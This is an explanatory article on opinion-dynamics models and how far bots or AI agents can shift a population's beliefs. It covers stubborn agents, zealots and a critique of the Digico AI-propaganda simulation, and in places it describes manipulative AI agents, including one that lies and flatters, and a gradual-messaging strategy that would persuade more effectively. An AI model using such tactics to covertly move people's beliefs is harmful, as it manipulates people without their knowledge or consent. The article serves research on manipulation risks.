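# Can artificial agents move a population's beliefs? What opinion-dynamics models show about manipulation and the weight people give to sources

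## What is an opinion-dynamics model, and what counts as manipulation in one?

Opinion dynamics is the study of how beliefs change in a group whose members influence one another. J. R. P. French published one of the first formal models in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot published the best-known version in 1974. Sociologists, economists, physicists and computer scientists have since added variants. Most of this work is about when a group comes to agree and when it splits into camps. A smaller part is about manipulation. Researchers place artificial agents among simulated people, have the agents promote one belief, and observe how far the simulated people's beliefs move.

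An agent in such a model represents a person as little more than a belief and a rule for changing it. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2018) contrasts agent-based models, which follow each individual, with compartmental models, which track only how many people are in each camp, much as epidemiologists count the infected and the recovered. Agent-based models make it easy to give a few individuals special properties, such as a belief that never changes.

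Opinion-dynamics models represent beliefs in several formats. *Opinion dynamics*, a review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), lists a yes or no, as in a referendum; a point on an ordered scale, such as the 0 to 10 answers in the European Social Survey; a real number between two limits; an unordered category, such as a choice among parties; and a vector with one entry for each of several topics. The format limits how beliefs can change. Two people at 2 and 8 on a scale can meet at 5, but supporters of two parties may have no halfway point.

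A network then determines who can send messages to whom. In the simplest models a message is the sender's belief, but in others the sender may transmit something it does not believe. The *belief weight* is how strongly one agent's messages count when another agent revises its belief. The *belief update* is the rule that combines the old belief, the messages and the weights into a new belief. Exposure and weight are separate, because a person can see a channel every day and give it no weight.

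### One round of averaging

DeGroot's rule is the plainest belief update. Each agent's new belief is a weighted average of everybody's current beliefs, its own included, and each agent's weights add up to 1:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Here $x_j(t)$ is agent *j*'s belief in round *t*, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each have a view on a planned tram line, scored from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour).

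| | Weight on Ann | Weight on Ben | Weight on Cal | Belief at the start | Belief after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | 36 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50 | 56 |
| Cal | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 90 | 74 |

Ann's new belief is 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 90, or 36. A second round moves the three people's beliefs to about 46, 57 and 67, and with further rounds, all three settle at 58.4.

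That final figure is itself a weighted average of the three starting beliefs, with about 21% of the weight on Ann's, 42% on Ben's and 37% on Cal's. Ann hardly listens to Cal, but his starting view counts for more than hers because Ben listens to him and she listens to Ben. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) states that "influence comes from being listened to", and a person has more influence when their listeners are influential too.

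Averaging of this kind easily leads to agreement. In *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, Hegselmann and Krause (2002) show that agents will reach consensus if any two of them both put some weight on a common third. This tendency towards agreement troubled the psychologist Robert Abelson in 1964, because real communities often stay divided. He wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get two lasting camps out of such a model. To produce lasting division, some later modellers added *anchoring*, a persistent pull on each agent towards its initial belief, while others changed who listens to whom.

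### Copying, ignoring and catching

Under the *voter rule*, agents copy each other's beliefs instead of compromising. At each step, a randomly chosen agent adopts the belief of a randomly chosen neighbour. A finite, connected group always ends in agreement, though it may take a long time. Starnini and colleagues report that when all agents have the same number of neighbours, a belief's chance of taking over the group equals the share of agents who held it at the start. If three agents in ten begin with "yes", everyone ends at "yes" in about 30% of runs.

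*Bounded confidence* is the assumption that agents listen only to others whose beliefs lie within a set distance of their own. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, each agent takes a plain average of all the beliefs within range, including its own. With a range of 35 points, Ann (20) and Ben (50) hear each other and both move to 35, while Cal (90) hears nobody else and stays at 90. The split is then permanent. Widening the range to 40 leads to full agreement instead, because Ben can now hear Cal as well as Ann. After one round the three stand at 35, 53 and 70, all within range of one another, and in the next round they all move to 53.

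In a pairwise version, two agents meet and each moves part of the way towards the other if the gap between their opinions is smaller than a confidence distance *r*. The survey *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (Noorazar, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that, on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly 1/(2*r*) camps remain at the end, so a distance of 0.1 leaves about five.

Contagion rules borrow from the study of disease. Under simple contagion, each contact passes a belief on with a fixed probability. Under threshold contagion, a listener adopts a belief once a set proportion of its neighbours hold it. Rabb, Cowen and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive cascades*, objected that neither rule takes account of what the listener already believes, which is a poor fit for beliefs bound up with a person's identity. Their own rule makes nearby beliefs easier to catch. On a seven-point scale from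 strong disbelief to strong belief, an agent adopts a belief *d* steps from its own with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(d-\gamma)}}$$

where γ sets the distance at which the odds are even and α sets how sharply they fall beyond it. With α = 4 and γ = 2, a belief one step away has a 0.982 chance of adoption. At three steps the chance is about 0.02, and at six, the full width of the scale, it is far below 0.001. The agent then jumps to the new belief rather than meeting the sender in the middle.

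Rabb and colleagues also tried a straight cut-off and a gentler, inverse-distance curve. They chose their curve because they wanted a rule under which people mostly disregard distant messages but occasionally give way to repetition. The psychology they cite is a reason to find the rule plausible, but the simulation's output is not further evidence for it, at least for the part of the behaviour they designed in.

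### Changing a belief and changing a weight

In the tram example, Ben gives Cal a weight of 0.3 in every round, whatever Cal does. That is a strong assumption, since people come to trust some sources and lose faith in others. A *weight update* is the rule by which the belief weights change over time. It may raise the weight of sources whose messages have been popular, lower the weight of sources that have misled the listener, or let the weights drift at random. *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024), a simulation of AI propaganda on a video platform, updates the weights at each step and then uses the new weights to update the beliefs.

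Bounded confidence resembles a weight update in that a source's effective weight drops to zero when its opinion is out of range, but the agents don't remember past rounds. If Cal comes back within range, Ben immediately gives him full weight again, even if the two have disagreed for a hundred rounds. A weight update in the fuller sense carries trust or distrust from one round to the next. Models in which agents cut ties with those who disagree and form new ones with the like-minded, which Starnini and colleagues call adaptive or coevolving, do something similar by changing the network, since a severed tie is a lasting weight of zero.

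The weight update alone can change where a belief ends up, as in this example from Hegselmann and Krause, with numbers added. Dora's belief stays at 90. Ed starts at 20, and each round he moves to a weighted average of his belief and Dora's. Suppose he trusts her less each time they talk, giving her a weight of 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. His trust approaches zero, but his belief still approaches 90. If the weights instead shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and so on, his belief approaches 55, halfway between their starting beliefs. The belief update is the same in both cases. Ed's falling trust keeps him short of 90 only if it falls fast enough that the weights add up to a finite total, as they do in the second case.

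### Measuring manipulation

Modellers call Dora a *stubborn agent* because she influences others but never changes her own belief. A *bot* is an artificial agent included in a model to promote one belief, and it is usually stubborn too. Researchers measure its success in two main ways.

The *target-belief share* is the proportion of human agents that end up with the promoted belief. When beliefs lie on a continuous scale, few agents reach an exact value, so modellers may use a target interval instead. Noorazar describes work by Hegselmann and others in which one strategic agent, which can state any opinion, tries to bring as many agents as possible into such an interval.

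The alternative is to measure the shift in beliefs against a run without the artificial agents. Suppose Cal is a bot, though one that changes its opinion more readily than most. If we remove him and let Ann and Ben keep for themselves the weight they used to give him, they settle at 38. With him they settled at 58.4, so his presence moved them by about 20 points. Yet the target-belief share is zero, since neither of them ended near 90. A study that reported only the share would therefore record a failure despite the considerable shift.

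Both measures need a baseline. With ten possible beliefs and no manipulation, about a tenth of the agents will hold the target belief by chance. Starting beliefs make a poor baseline because people change their minds anyway. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about real users and discusses attempts to estimate "natural shifts", the changes that would have happened without the system. In a simulation, the researcher can run the alternative but still has to decide what it is. Suppose the alternative removes Cal. Ann and Ben settle at 38 if each keeps the weight they gave Cal for their own opinion, but at 36 if they share it out in proportion to their other weights. A baseline can also keep the artificial agents, as Bossens and colleagues did when they removed only the agents' special advantages. That comparison measures the effect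 of the advantages rather than the effect of the agents' presence.

Neither number establishes that anyone was manipulated in the ordinary sense of the word. Cal's 20 points are the same 20 points if he is a lobbyist's bot or an engineer who has read the plans. Carroll and colleagues find that notions of manipulation by AI systems turn on four things:

- incentives: whether influencing people raises the reward that the system receives in training;
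- intent: whether the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective;
- covertness: how far people are unaware of the way in which the system is trying to change them;
- harm.

Covertness matters to them because a person cannot consent to influence they do not notice. It is also one way to tell manipulation from persuasion. Most belief-share models either leave covertness out or assume it. The simulated video platform, for instance, assumes that human and AI videos are indistinguishable.

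Intent is harder to attribute. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several parties whose intentions might count when an AI system influences someone, including the designer, the user and the product itself. It also suggests the option of asking only which effects were foreseeable. In a model, the programmer fixes a bot's belief, and the same code can represent a bot run by a government, an advertiser or a charity.

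Influence in these models also need not involve deception or falsehood. Where agents exchange their beliefs directly, no agent can lie. Where messages and beliefs can differ, a propaganda bot with its belief fixed at 0 is still sincere when it sends the message "0". That message is usually not false either, because 0 is one end of a scale and most of these models contain no fact for it to contradict. A high target-belief share is therefore evidence of influence, but calling that influence manipulation requires a further argument about concealment, intent or harm.

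### Why researchers simulate

Researchers could not ethically try to give half a country an extreme belief to see whether a method works. Observing existing platforms is also difficult. Carroll and colleagues note that outsiders need the owners' permission to monitor a deployed recommender system, and that owners rarely give it when the findings could embarrass them. Bossens and colleagues add that data from real networks do not let a researcher vary one factor and hold the rest constant. In a simulation, the researcher can keep the network, the starting beliefs and even the random numbers the same, and change only the weight update. Simulations can also run quickly. Most of the experiments by Bossens and colleagues comprised 80 runs and finished in 10 to 20 minutes.

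With fixed weights, linear algebra gives the final beliefs exactly. Most of its tools no longer apply when the weights depend on the beliefs, as they do under bounded confidence, which is largely why Hegselmann and Krause turned to simulation.

The modeller controls only what they have written down, and data on people often fit more than one rule. Starnini and colleagues compare averaging with "directional updating", under which any message from the positive side of neutral makes a belief more positive and any message from the negative side makes it more negative. If a person at −2 hears a message at +1, both rules move their belief up, so an observer could not tell which one the person is following. If the message is at −1, averaging still moves the belief up, towards −1, but directional updating moves it further down. A bot sending this mildly negative message would therefore make the person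 more moderate if they average, but more extreme if they update directionally.

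## Can a few agents that never change their minds carry everyone else?

Under plain averaging, a single stubborn agent can bring a whole group to its own view, given enough time. In the tram example, Ann, Ben and Cal settled at 58.4, partly because Cal, who began at 90, moved toward Ben. If Cal instead stays at 90 whatever he hears, and Ann and Ben keep their old weights, Ann is at 83 and Ben at 85 after ten rounds. After twenty rounds both are above 89, and they keep getting closer to 90 with each further round.

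### One stubborn agent and no rival

This happens because Ann's belief in any round is a mixture of what she, Ben and Cal believed one round earlier, and her and Ben's earlier beliefs were mixtures too. The further back we trace these mixtures, the more of Ann's belief comes from Cal, who takes nothing from Ann or Ben. The part that comes from Ann's and Ben's own starting beliefs therefore shrinks towards zero.

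Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2020), in *On the Impact of Random Actions on Opinion Dynamics*, prove that one stubborn agent eventually brings everyone to its own belief if at least one ordinary agent gives it some weight and the ordinary agents all influence one another, directly or through others. The weights that ordinary agents give each other form a matrix *Q*, and *Qⁿ* gives the influence that their starting beliefs still have after *n* rounds. If even one agent gives the stubborn agent some weight, one row of *Q* adds up to less than 1, which is enough to make *Qⁿ* shrink to zero. Earlier work had assumed that every ordinary agent trusted the stubborn one. A slightly weaker form of the result holds when agents see only each other's yes-or-no actions, which each agent chooses at random with a probability equal to its belief.

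The speed is easiest to see with identical people. Suppose every human starts at 0, a bot stays at 1, and each human gives the bot 1% of the weight. The other 99% goes to humans, who all hold the same belief, so it does not matter how they divide it. If *x* is that shared belief, then

$$1 - x(t+1) = 0.99\,\bigl(1 - x(t)\bigr), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1 - x(t) = 0.99^t$$

The gap between the humans and the bot is multiplied by 0.99 in each round, and it halves in about 69 rounds. Other weights change the speed but not the end point:

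| Weight on the bot | Rounds to halve the gap | Rounds to close 99% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 4,603 |
| 1% | 69 | 458 |
| 10% | 7 | 44 |

A bot can move everyone's beliefs even if only one human listens to it. If 100 humans average one another's beliefs equally and only one of them gives the bot any weight, just 1%, the average gap between the humans' beliefs and the bot's shrinks by 0.01% per round. The gap takes about 6,900 rounds to halve, but all 100 humans still end at the bot's belief of 1.

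### Two stubborn agents who disagree

Now add a second bot that stays at 0, and let each human give it 1% as well. The humans settle at 0.5. If they give the bot at 0 three times as much weight as the bot at 1, they settle at 0.25. In general they end at

$$\frac{w_1}{w_0 + w_1}$$

where $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the weights on the bots at 1 and at 0. Only the ratio matters for the end point. Two bots with a hundredth of a percent each would also hold the population at 0.5, though it would take far longer to get there.

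The humans in this example agree because they all have the same exposure to both bots. If their exposure differed, they would settle on different opinions. Starnini and colleagues describe a model of this kind, published by Taylor in 1968, in which several outside sources with fixed opinions influence a group. The group always ends in the same pattern of disagreement, whatever its members believed at the start.

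Beliefs may never settle if people meet at random. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010), agents meet in pairs at random moments. After a meeting, an ordinary agent moves part of the way towards the belief of the agent it met. Stubborn agents, which never change their beliefs, might represent media sources, political parties or opinion leaders.

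Their simplest case has one ordinary person and two stubborn agents, whose beliefs are fixed at 0 and 1. The person is equally likely to meet either agent and moves halfway towards it each time. Sooner or later the person will meet the agent at 1 ten times in a row, which brings the person's belief within a thousandth of 1. Later, ten meetings in a row with the agent at 0 will bring it just as close to 0. The belief therefore never settles, and in the long run it spends equal time in equal-sized parts of the scale. If the person is less impressionable and moves only 1% of the way at each meeting, the long-run average is still 0.5, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.035.

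Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in networks of any shape. An ordinary agent within reach of two stubborn agents with different beliefs never lastingly agrees with anyone else, because its own belief fluctuates forever. If all the stubborn agents within its reach hold the same belief, it converges to that belief, as in the single-bot case.

Each side's share of influence depends on its position in the network. To find the shares for a given person, we can again trace the belief backwards, this time one link at a time. We pick someone the person listens to, with a probability that depends on how often the two meet and how far the person's belief moves when they do. Then we pick someone that agent listens to, and continue until we reach a stubborn agent. The chance of ending at a particular stubborn agent is that agent's share of influence over the person. The person's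 long-run average belief is the average of the stubborn agents' beliefs, weighted by these shares.

On a line of four agents with stubborn agents at the two ends, each of the two agents in between takes two-thirds of its average belief from the nearer end and one-third from the farther one. In a star, where everyone is linked only to a central agent, a stubborn agent at the centre fully determines the average beliefs of the agents who aren't stubborn, and a stubborn rival at the edge has no influence. If both stubborn agents are at the edge, each has half the influence.

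When two groups are tightly linked internally, each side's stubborn agent keeps most of the influence over its own members. Acemoglu and colleagues take two groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else, put one stubborn agent in each, and join the groups by a single link between two ordinary members. With six agents per group, most members take 90% of their average belief from their own side's stubborn agent, and the two members on the link take 80%. As the groups grow, all these figures approach 100%, which leaves two camps. In networks where influence spreads quickly and the stubborn agents have only a small part of the links, nearly everyone's average belief draws on the stubborn agents in about the same proportions. Those people can still disagree at any given moment, because only their averages match.

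### Zealots in the voter model

Stubborn agents have a similar effect when people copy opinions instead of averaging them. In the voter model, these agents are usually called zealots. Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Breaking co-existence* that a single zealot guarantees that everyone in a finite population will end up agreeing with it. If there are zealots on both sides, the ordinary voters may all agree for a while, but eventually one of them copies an opposing zealot and the agreement ends.

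In *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007) calculated how many zealots, or agents that never change their minds, it takes to keep a population divided. With one zealot per side, every split of the vote is equally likely in the long run, including near-unanimity. With more zealots, equally many on each side, the vote's typical distance from an even split shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number, regardless of population size. By this formula, 50 zealots on each side would keep a population of a million within about five percentage points of an even split roughly two-thirds of the time, although only one person in ten thousand would be a zealot.

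A few zealots can have a large effect because ordinary voters copy each other in both directions, and these changes cancel out on average. The zealots exert the only consistent pull. In a larger population that pull works more slowly, but the random drift away from an even split slows down to the same degree.

When the camps are unequal, a side's average share of the vote equals its share of the zealots. In a population of 1,000 with 120 zealots on one side and 60 on the other, the larger camp averages two-thirds of the vote. A side can therefore prevent consensus while winning few votes. One zealot facing 99 opposing zealots makes lasting unanimity impossible, but the other side still averages 99% of the vote.

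The zealots' positions also matter. Mobilia and colleagues simulated 1,000 voters on a square grid with one zealot for each side. When the two zealots were neighbours, their effects largely cancelled and the population spent most of its time close to unanimity on one side or the other, which it did not do when the zealots were far apart.

The same paper compares simulated runs with US presidential elections from 1876 to 2004, in which the winner's share ranged from 47.8% to 61.05%. The swings look similar, but many other processes could produce swings of that size, so the similarity is weak evidence that zealots caused the real ones.

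*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports much the same pattern in simulations whose agents are language models. Stubborn camps held the two extremes, and more pliable agents settled between them, close to where an averaging model with stubbornness predicted. When the researchers raised the committed minority from 5% to 40% of the population, the majority's average belief rose smoothly, with no tipping point. However, the researchers set each agent's stubbornness themselves, so the match is evidence that language-model agents can follow these equations, but not that people do.

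### What total capture depends on

A lone bot wins everyone over only if it has unlimited time and no rival, and if people are not anchored to their initial opinions and will listen to anyone.

A bot that people barely trust takes a long time to move their beliefs. A round has no fixed length in these models, but if people revise a belief once a day, a bot with 1% of the weight closes half the gap in ten weeks. A bot with 0.1% needs almost two years, which is too long for most election campaigns.

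The wait can also grow with the population. In *Nonlinear q-voter model with inflexible zealots* (2015), Mobilia studied a version of the voter model in which several neighbours must agree before an agent follows them. With zealots on one side only, that side always wins eventually. If the zealots are numerous enough, or their side starts with enough ordinary supporters, the time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the population. Otherwise it grows exponentially, so adding a given number of people multiplies the wait by a fixed factor. The population then stays divided until an unusually large random swing moves it to the zealots' side, which in a large society could take longer than any realistic period.

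One strongly biased agent may not be able to win over an infinite group, even with unlimited time. In *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* (2003), Mobilia placed such an agent on an endless grid where people copy only their neighbours. On a line or a flat grid, the group moved towards full agreement with that agent. In three or more dimensions, the agent's influence varied with distance, and it could not win over everybody.

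A bot can have no effect at all if people listen only to opinions close to their own. Under bounded confidence with a range of 0.5, humans at 0 ignore a bot at 1 and stay at 0 forever. The theorem for averaging requires a chain of listeners from the bot to every human, and here no human listens to the bot. A bot could avoid this problem by starting closer to its audience, but then it would no longer be stubborn.

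Anchoring prevents complete capture because a person's attachment to a starting belief works like a private stubborn agent that never leaves. *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (Singh, Moharir and Saharsrabudhe, 2026) includes a related feature, a constant part of each person's bias that no message removes. When the ordinary people are otherwise alike, a single bot raises their long-run belief only if its fixed bias is higher than the level they would have reached without it. A bot with a bias of 0.6 towards "yes" therefore cannot raise support in a population that would otherwise settle at 0.7, whatever the shape of the network. The paper also shows that rival bots can cancel each other out exactly, but only if at least one has a bias above the level people would reach without bots, at least one has a bias below it, and the bots' influence is suitably distributed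 across the network.

Whether zealots can win over everyone also depends on how ordinary people influence one another. In the standard voter model, a group's influence is proportional to its size. Kitching and colleagues point out that experiments with human participants have sometimes found that influence grows more slowly than group size, which gives small groups more influence than their size alone would give them. Suppose influence grows with the square root of a group's share, so that a 1% minority has a tenth of the influence of a unanimous population instead of a hundredth. According to their equation, if zealots for one side make up 10% of a very large population, about 41% of the population still ends up on the other side. Even if half the population are zealots, about 15% still end up on the other side. None of these dissenters is a zealot, but their view survives because it has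 disproportionate influence when few people hold it.

Colaiori and Castellano (2016), in *Consensus versus persistence of disagreement in opinion formation*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which people can be undecided. If meetings between ordinary people who disagree tend to produce converts to the zealots' side, any proportion of zealots, however small, wins over everyone. If those meetings mostly leave people undecided, or favour the other side, dissent can survive until the zealots pass a critical share of the population. That share is about 78% in one of their numerical cases, where ordinary opponents are highly persuasive and a zealot who meets one converts them only a tenth of the time and leaves them undecided another tenth.

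The assumption that most plainly fails in practice is that the stubborn agents have no rivals. On almost any contested question, some parties, campaigners and ordinary citizens on both sides will not change their minds. Fotouhi and Rabbat (2012), in *The Effect of Exogenous Inputs and Defiant Agents on Opinion Dynamics*, modelled a constant media bias towards one opinion together with stubborn agents who held the opposite one. The population remained split, and with enough stubborn agents the majority went against the media.

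A bot can still shift a population's beliefs substantially when a rival prevents total capture. If humans give 1% of their weight to a stubborn source at 0, and a bot at 1 then gains another 1%, the population moves from 0 to 0.5. The source at 0 would need nine times the bot's weight to hold the shift to 0.1. This assumes that the humans keep giving the bot 1% of their weight for as long as it repeats its message. If they lose trust in it quickly enough, as Ed did with Dora, its influence can run out before they reach the predicted level.

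## How did the Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs test artificial propagandists?

A bot that starts with 1% of everybody's belief weight already has an audience, but a propagandist on a real platform has to win one first. Bossens and colleagues included this competition for attention in the Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs, or Digico, a simulation first posted in December 2024 and later revised. AI agents and human agents run channels on an imitation video platform. The researchers measure how many views the AIs get and how many humans end up with one extreme belief.

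The main experiments have 30 agents: ten AIs and two groups of ten humans. Beliefs and messages are both whole numbers from 0 to 9. A belief might stand for a position on a contested issue or a product's rating. The researchers kept the population small because a person follows a limited number of channels over a short period. They used two groups of humans to see whether groups that start out alike drift apart.

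Ten of the 30 agents are labeled "AI". They follow the same rules as the humans except where the researchers give them an advantage.

### Fifty steps at a time

Each step of the simulation has five parts:

1. Every agent sends a message. A small neural network chooses it, using the messages that the agent saw in the previous step.
2. Every agent sees four messages from other agents. The recommendation system picks them at random, but some have much better chances than others.
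3. Every agent receives a reward, which is the number of agents that saw its message minus a belief-violation penalty if the message differs from its own belief.
4. The weight update changes how much each agent trusts each of the others.
5. The belief update changes what the agents believe.

With 30 agents seeing four messages each, there are 120 views to share out per step, so one channel's gain is another's loss.

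After every 50 steps, an evolutionary algorithm revises the agents' neural networks. For each of the three groups, it keeps an average set of network parameters and gives every agent a random variation on that average. It then moves the average towards the variations that earned the most reward and adjusts how widely it searches next time. The 50 steps and the revision make up one generation. Agents keep their beliefs and belief weights between generations, so each new generation consists of the same agents with revised networks. A run lasts 1,000 generations, in which each human revises its belief 50,000 times.

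By the end, the three groups have very different messaging strategies. The average distance between two agents' network parameters is about 0.1 within a group and 1.2 to 1.6 between groups. The two human groups also diverge from each other, even though they evolve under identical rules, so the difference between the AIs' strategies and the humans' isn't evidence of anything peculiar to AIs.

### Which messages people see

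The recommendation system gives each pair of a listener *i* and a sender *j* a score, and a higher score means a better chance that the listener sees the sender's message:

$$\exp\bigl(-K_c\,\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert \;-\; K_I\,e^{\,C_i-C_j} \;-\; |b_i-m_j|\bigr)$$

The first term lowers the score when the two agents are far apart in an abstract space that stands for geography, social class and the like. The second term represents status through each agent's fixed influence score, $C$, and $K_I$ sets how much a difference in influence matters. The third term lowers the score when the message $m_j$ is far from the listener's belief $b_i$, so agents mostly see messages they already agree with. Other things being equal, a listener at 5 has nearly three times the probability of seeing a message of 5 as of seeing a message of 4, and about 150 times the probability of seeing a message of 0.

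Status can outweigh both of the other terms. Suppose two senders are equally far from a listener and send the same message, but one is a point above the listener in influence and the other a point below. The higher-status sender's score is 1.6 times the other's if $K_I$ is 0.2, about ten times if $K_I$ is 1, and about 127,000 times if $K_I$ is 5.

Bossens and colleagues varied $K_I$ from 0.2 to 5 with AIs that had every advantage, including high influence scores. The AIs' share of views rose from 60% to 95%, although they were only a third of the population. The researchers also hid up to half of the channels from each agent, always those least likely to reach it. This added only one or two percentage points to the AIs' share, presumably because those channels already got few views.

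### How a message changes a belief

Once an agent has seen its four messages, it picks its next belief at random, with better odds for some beliefs than for others. The score for moving to belief *b* is

$$\exp\Bigl(C_b \sum_{j\,:\,m_j=b} \frac{W_{ij}}{|b-b_i|}\Bigr)$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the belief weight that listener *i* gives to sender *j*, and the sum covers the senders whose message was *b*. The belief factor $C_b$ sets how strongly messages count. A message therefore changes a listener's beliefs more if the listener trusts its source and if its content is close to what the listener already believes. The recommendation system's influence score affects whether a listener sees a message, but it does not appear in this rule.

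For example, a listener might have a belief of 5, with a belief factor of 5. Three AIs, each with a weight of 0.6, send the message 0, and one human with a weight of 0.3 sends the message 4.

| Possible next belief | Who sent it | Distance from 5 | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three AIs, total weight 1.8 | 5 | $e^{1.8}$ ≈ 6.0 | 35% |
| 4 | One human, weight 0.3 | 1 | $e^{1.5}$ ≈ 4.5 | 26% |
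| 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 or 9 | Nobody | 1 to 4 | $e^{0}$ = 1 each | 6% each |

The AIs have six times the human's weight, but their message is five times as far away, so they end up only slightly ahead. The seven beliefs that nobody sent have a combined 40% chance of being adopted, because even a belief with no support has a score of 1. This listener could move to 9 without hearing anyone argue for it.

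The percentages in the table depend on a step that the paper leaves out, which is dividing each score by the total for the nine beliefs. The paper presents the scores themselves as probabilities, even though a score can be 6 and a probability cannot exceed 1. The omission may come from the contagion model by Rabb and colleagues that Digico extends. A listener in that model considers one message at a time and either adopts it or keeps its old belief, so the probabilities of adopting different beliefs need not add up to 1. In Digico they must, because listeners choose among several beliefs at once.

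The table also leaves out the possibility that the listener stays at 5, where the distance is zero and the formula divides by zero. A program needs some convention for this case, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose the human in the example sends 5 instead of 4. If the program treats zero distance as 1, the listener has a 24% chance of staying at 5 and a 33% chance of moving to 0. If it uses 0.5 instead, those chances become 59% and 18%. With 0.1, the listener is practically certain to stay.

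This gap in the formula affects the study's main outcome. The formula is undefined when a human who has already moved to 0 keeps hearing "0" from the AIs, so how firmly converts stay at 0 depends on a detail missing from the equations. The public code repository, *digico* by bossdm, lists belief diffusion among its features, so a reader could look up how the code handles this case.

Digico's rule also makes long jumps fairly easy. Under the curve that Rabb and colleagues chose, a listener has about a 0.0006% chance of adopting a belief five steps away. In the example above, three trusted AIs give a listener a 35% chance at that distance. Rabb and colleagues decided against an inverse-distance curve, which is closer to Digico's rule. With that curve at moderate settings, a media outlet could bring everyone to one end of the scale and then, by changing its message, quickly bring them all to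 the other. They thought this poorly described beliefs that matter to people's identity. Digico may therefore overstate how readily people abandon such beliefs, though it may suit product ratings better.

A more skilful propagandist could do much better under this rule. If the three AIs in the example sent 4 instead of 0, the listener would move to 4 with a probability above 99.9%, and they could then send 3, and so on down the scale. Digico's AIs have little reason to learn this, because they are rewarded for views and not for changing minds, and an AI with a belief of 0 is penalised for sending 4. These "propagandists" are in effect channels that seek views and happen to share a fixed opinion. Agents that evolved to persuade might be more effective.

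### What each advantage achieved

Bossens and colleagues tested four advantages, first one at a time and then together. The AIs could post more often than humans, evolve faster, have more influence on the recommendation system, or have fixed beliefs. Fixed beliefs make the AIs stubborn agents, and this advantage came in two versions. In one, each AI kept whatever belief it started with. In the other, all ten AIs had a belief of 0, which is the target belief in all the results. The results below are averages over four different weight updates.

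With no advantages, the AIs got 34% of the views, about what ten agents out of 30 would get by chance. With all four advantages, they got up to 84%. Influence had the largest effect, taking the AIs to 68% on its own, followed by faster posting. Faster evolution had little effect. Views followed a similar pattern in a version with 300 agents, where faster evolution left the AIs at 32% and faster posting took them to 60%. Most of the AIs' gain in views came from advantages that the researchers gave them at the start, although the paper's subtitle is about whether evolution favours AI over humans.

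The results for beliefs were different. With no advantages for the AIs, 5% of humans ended at 0, the target belief. Giving the AIs more influence doubled their views, but 4% of humans ended at 0. Fixing all the AIs' beliefs at 0 raised the share to 48%, although the AIs still got only 34% of the views. Adding the other three advantages raised it only to 49%. Judging from the paper's overall averages, faster posting, faster evolution and randomly fixed beliefs each left an average of 6% or 7% of humans at 0 when used alone.

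The 5% is lower than the 10% we would expect if humans spread evenly over the ten beliefs, probably because 0 is at the end of the scale. If listeners are spread evenly, a message of 5 gets about a third more from the belief-matching term in the recommendation score than a message of 0, because it has close neighbours on both sides. The belief rule also makes nearby beliefs easier to adopt, so both rules draw people away from the ends.

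Each AI's belief is fixed, but the neural network still chooses its messages. The design pushes AIs at 0 towards sending 0 in two ways. The belief-violation penalty is smallest for them when they send 0. AIs also watch videos, and ten viewers who always believe 0 are very unlikely to see a message of 5. This gives both AI and human channels that seek views a reason to send low numbers, so some of the propaganda in Digico may come from humans trying to attract AI viewers.

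### Attention without persuasion

These results suggest that persuasion doesn't always depend on audience size. An AI can double its audience without winning anyone over to a particular belief, and AIs with an ordinary audience can win over almost half the humans if they all keep to one position.

But the 4% for influential AIs is weak evidence for this. Those AIs had no common belief to promote, so the humans had no particular reason to gather at 0. The AIs may have moved people a long way in other directions, which the share of humans at 0 would not reflect. There is a hint of this in the runs where AIs had all four advantages but kept their random starting beliefs. On average, 10% of the humans ended at 0, but when belief weights never changed, the spread between runs was larger than the average. The humans may have followed AIs that happened to start near 0 in some runs and AIs elsewhere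 in others.

A better test compares AIs that all promote 0 and differ only in their other advantages. In that comparison, faster posting, faster evolution and more influence together added one percentage point.

Time probably explains part of this. In the averaging models, a stubborn agent with no stubborn rival eventually brings everyone to its belief, and extra weight only makes that happen sooner. Digico has no stubborn humans, and 50,000 belief updates leave plenty of time even for AIs with a modest audience. Once many humans are near 0, they also tend to send low numbers themselves, so an extra AI view often replaces a similar human message. The share stays well below 100% partly because the belief rule keeps giving people a chance of moving to beliefs that nobody sent. The share is also an average of results that range from 22% to 72% depending on the weight update.

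In a very different simulation, an agent could also hold a central position and still fail to persuade. *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2026) modelled 50 agents who gossip about how honest each of them is. One agent always lies and tries to convince everyone that it is honest. It praises itself to well-regarded agents in groups of five or six, and in private it flatters agents it considers dishonest, who then tend to speak well of it to others. Each lie, by any agent, has a 10% chance of producing a visible sign, like a blush, so listeners get some evidence against the manipulator.

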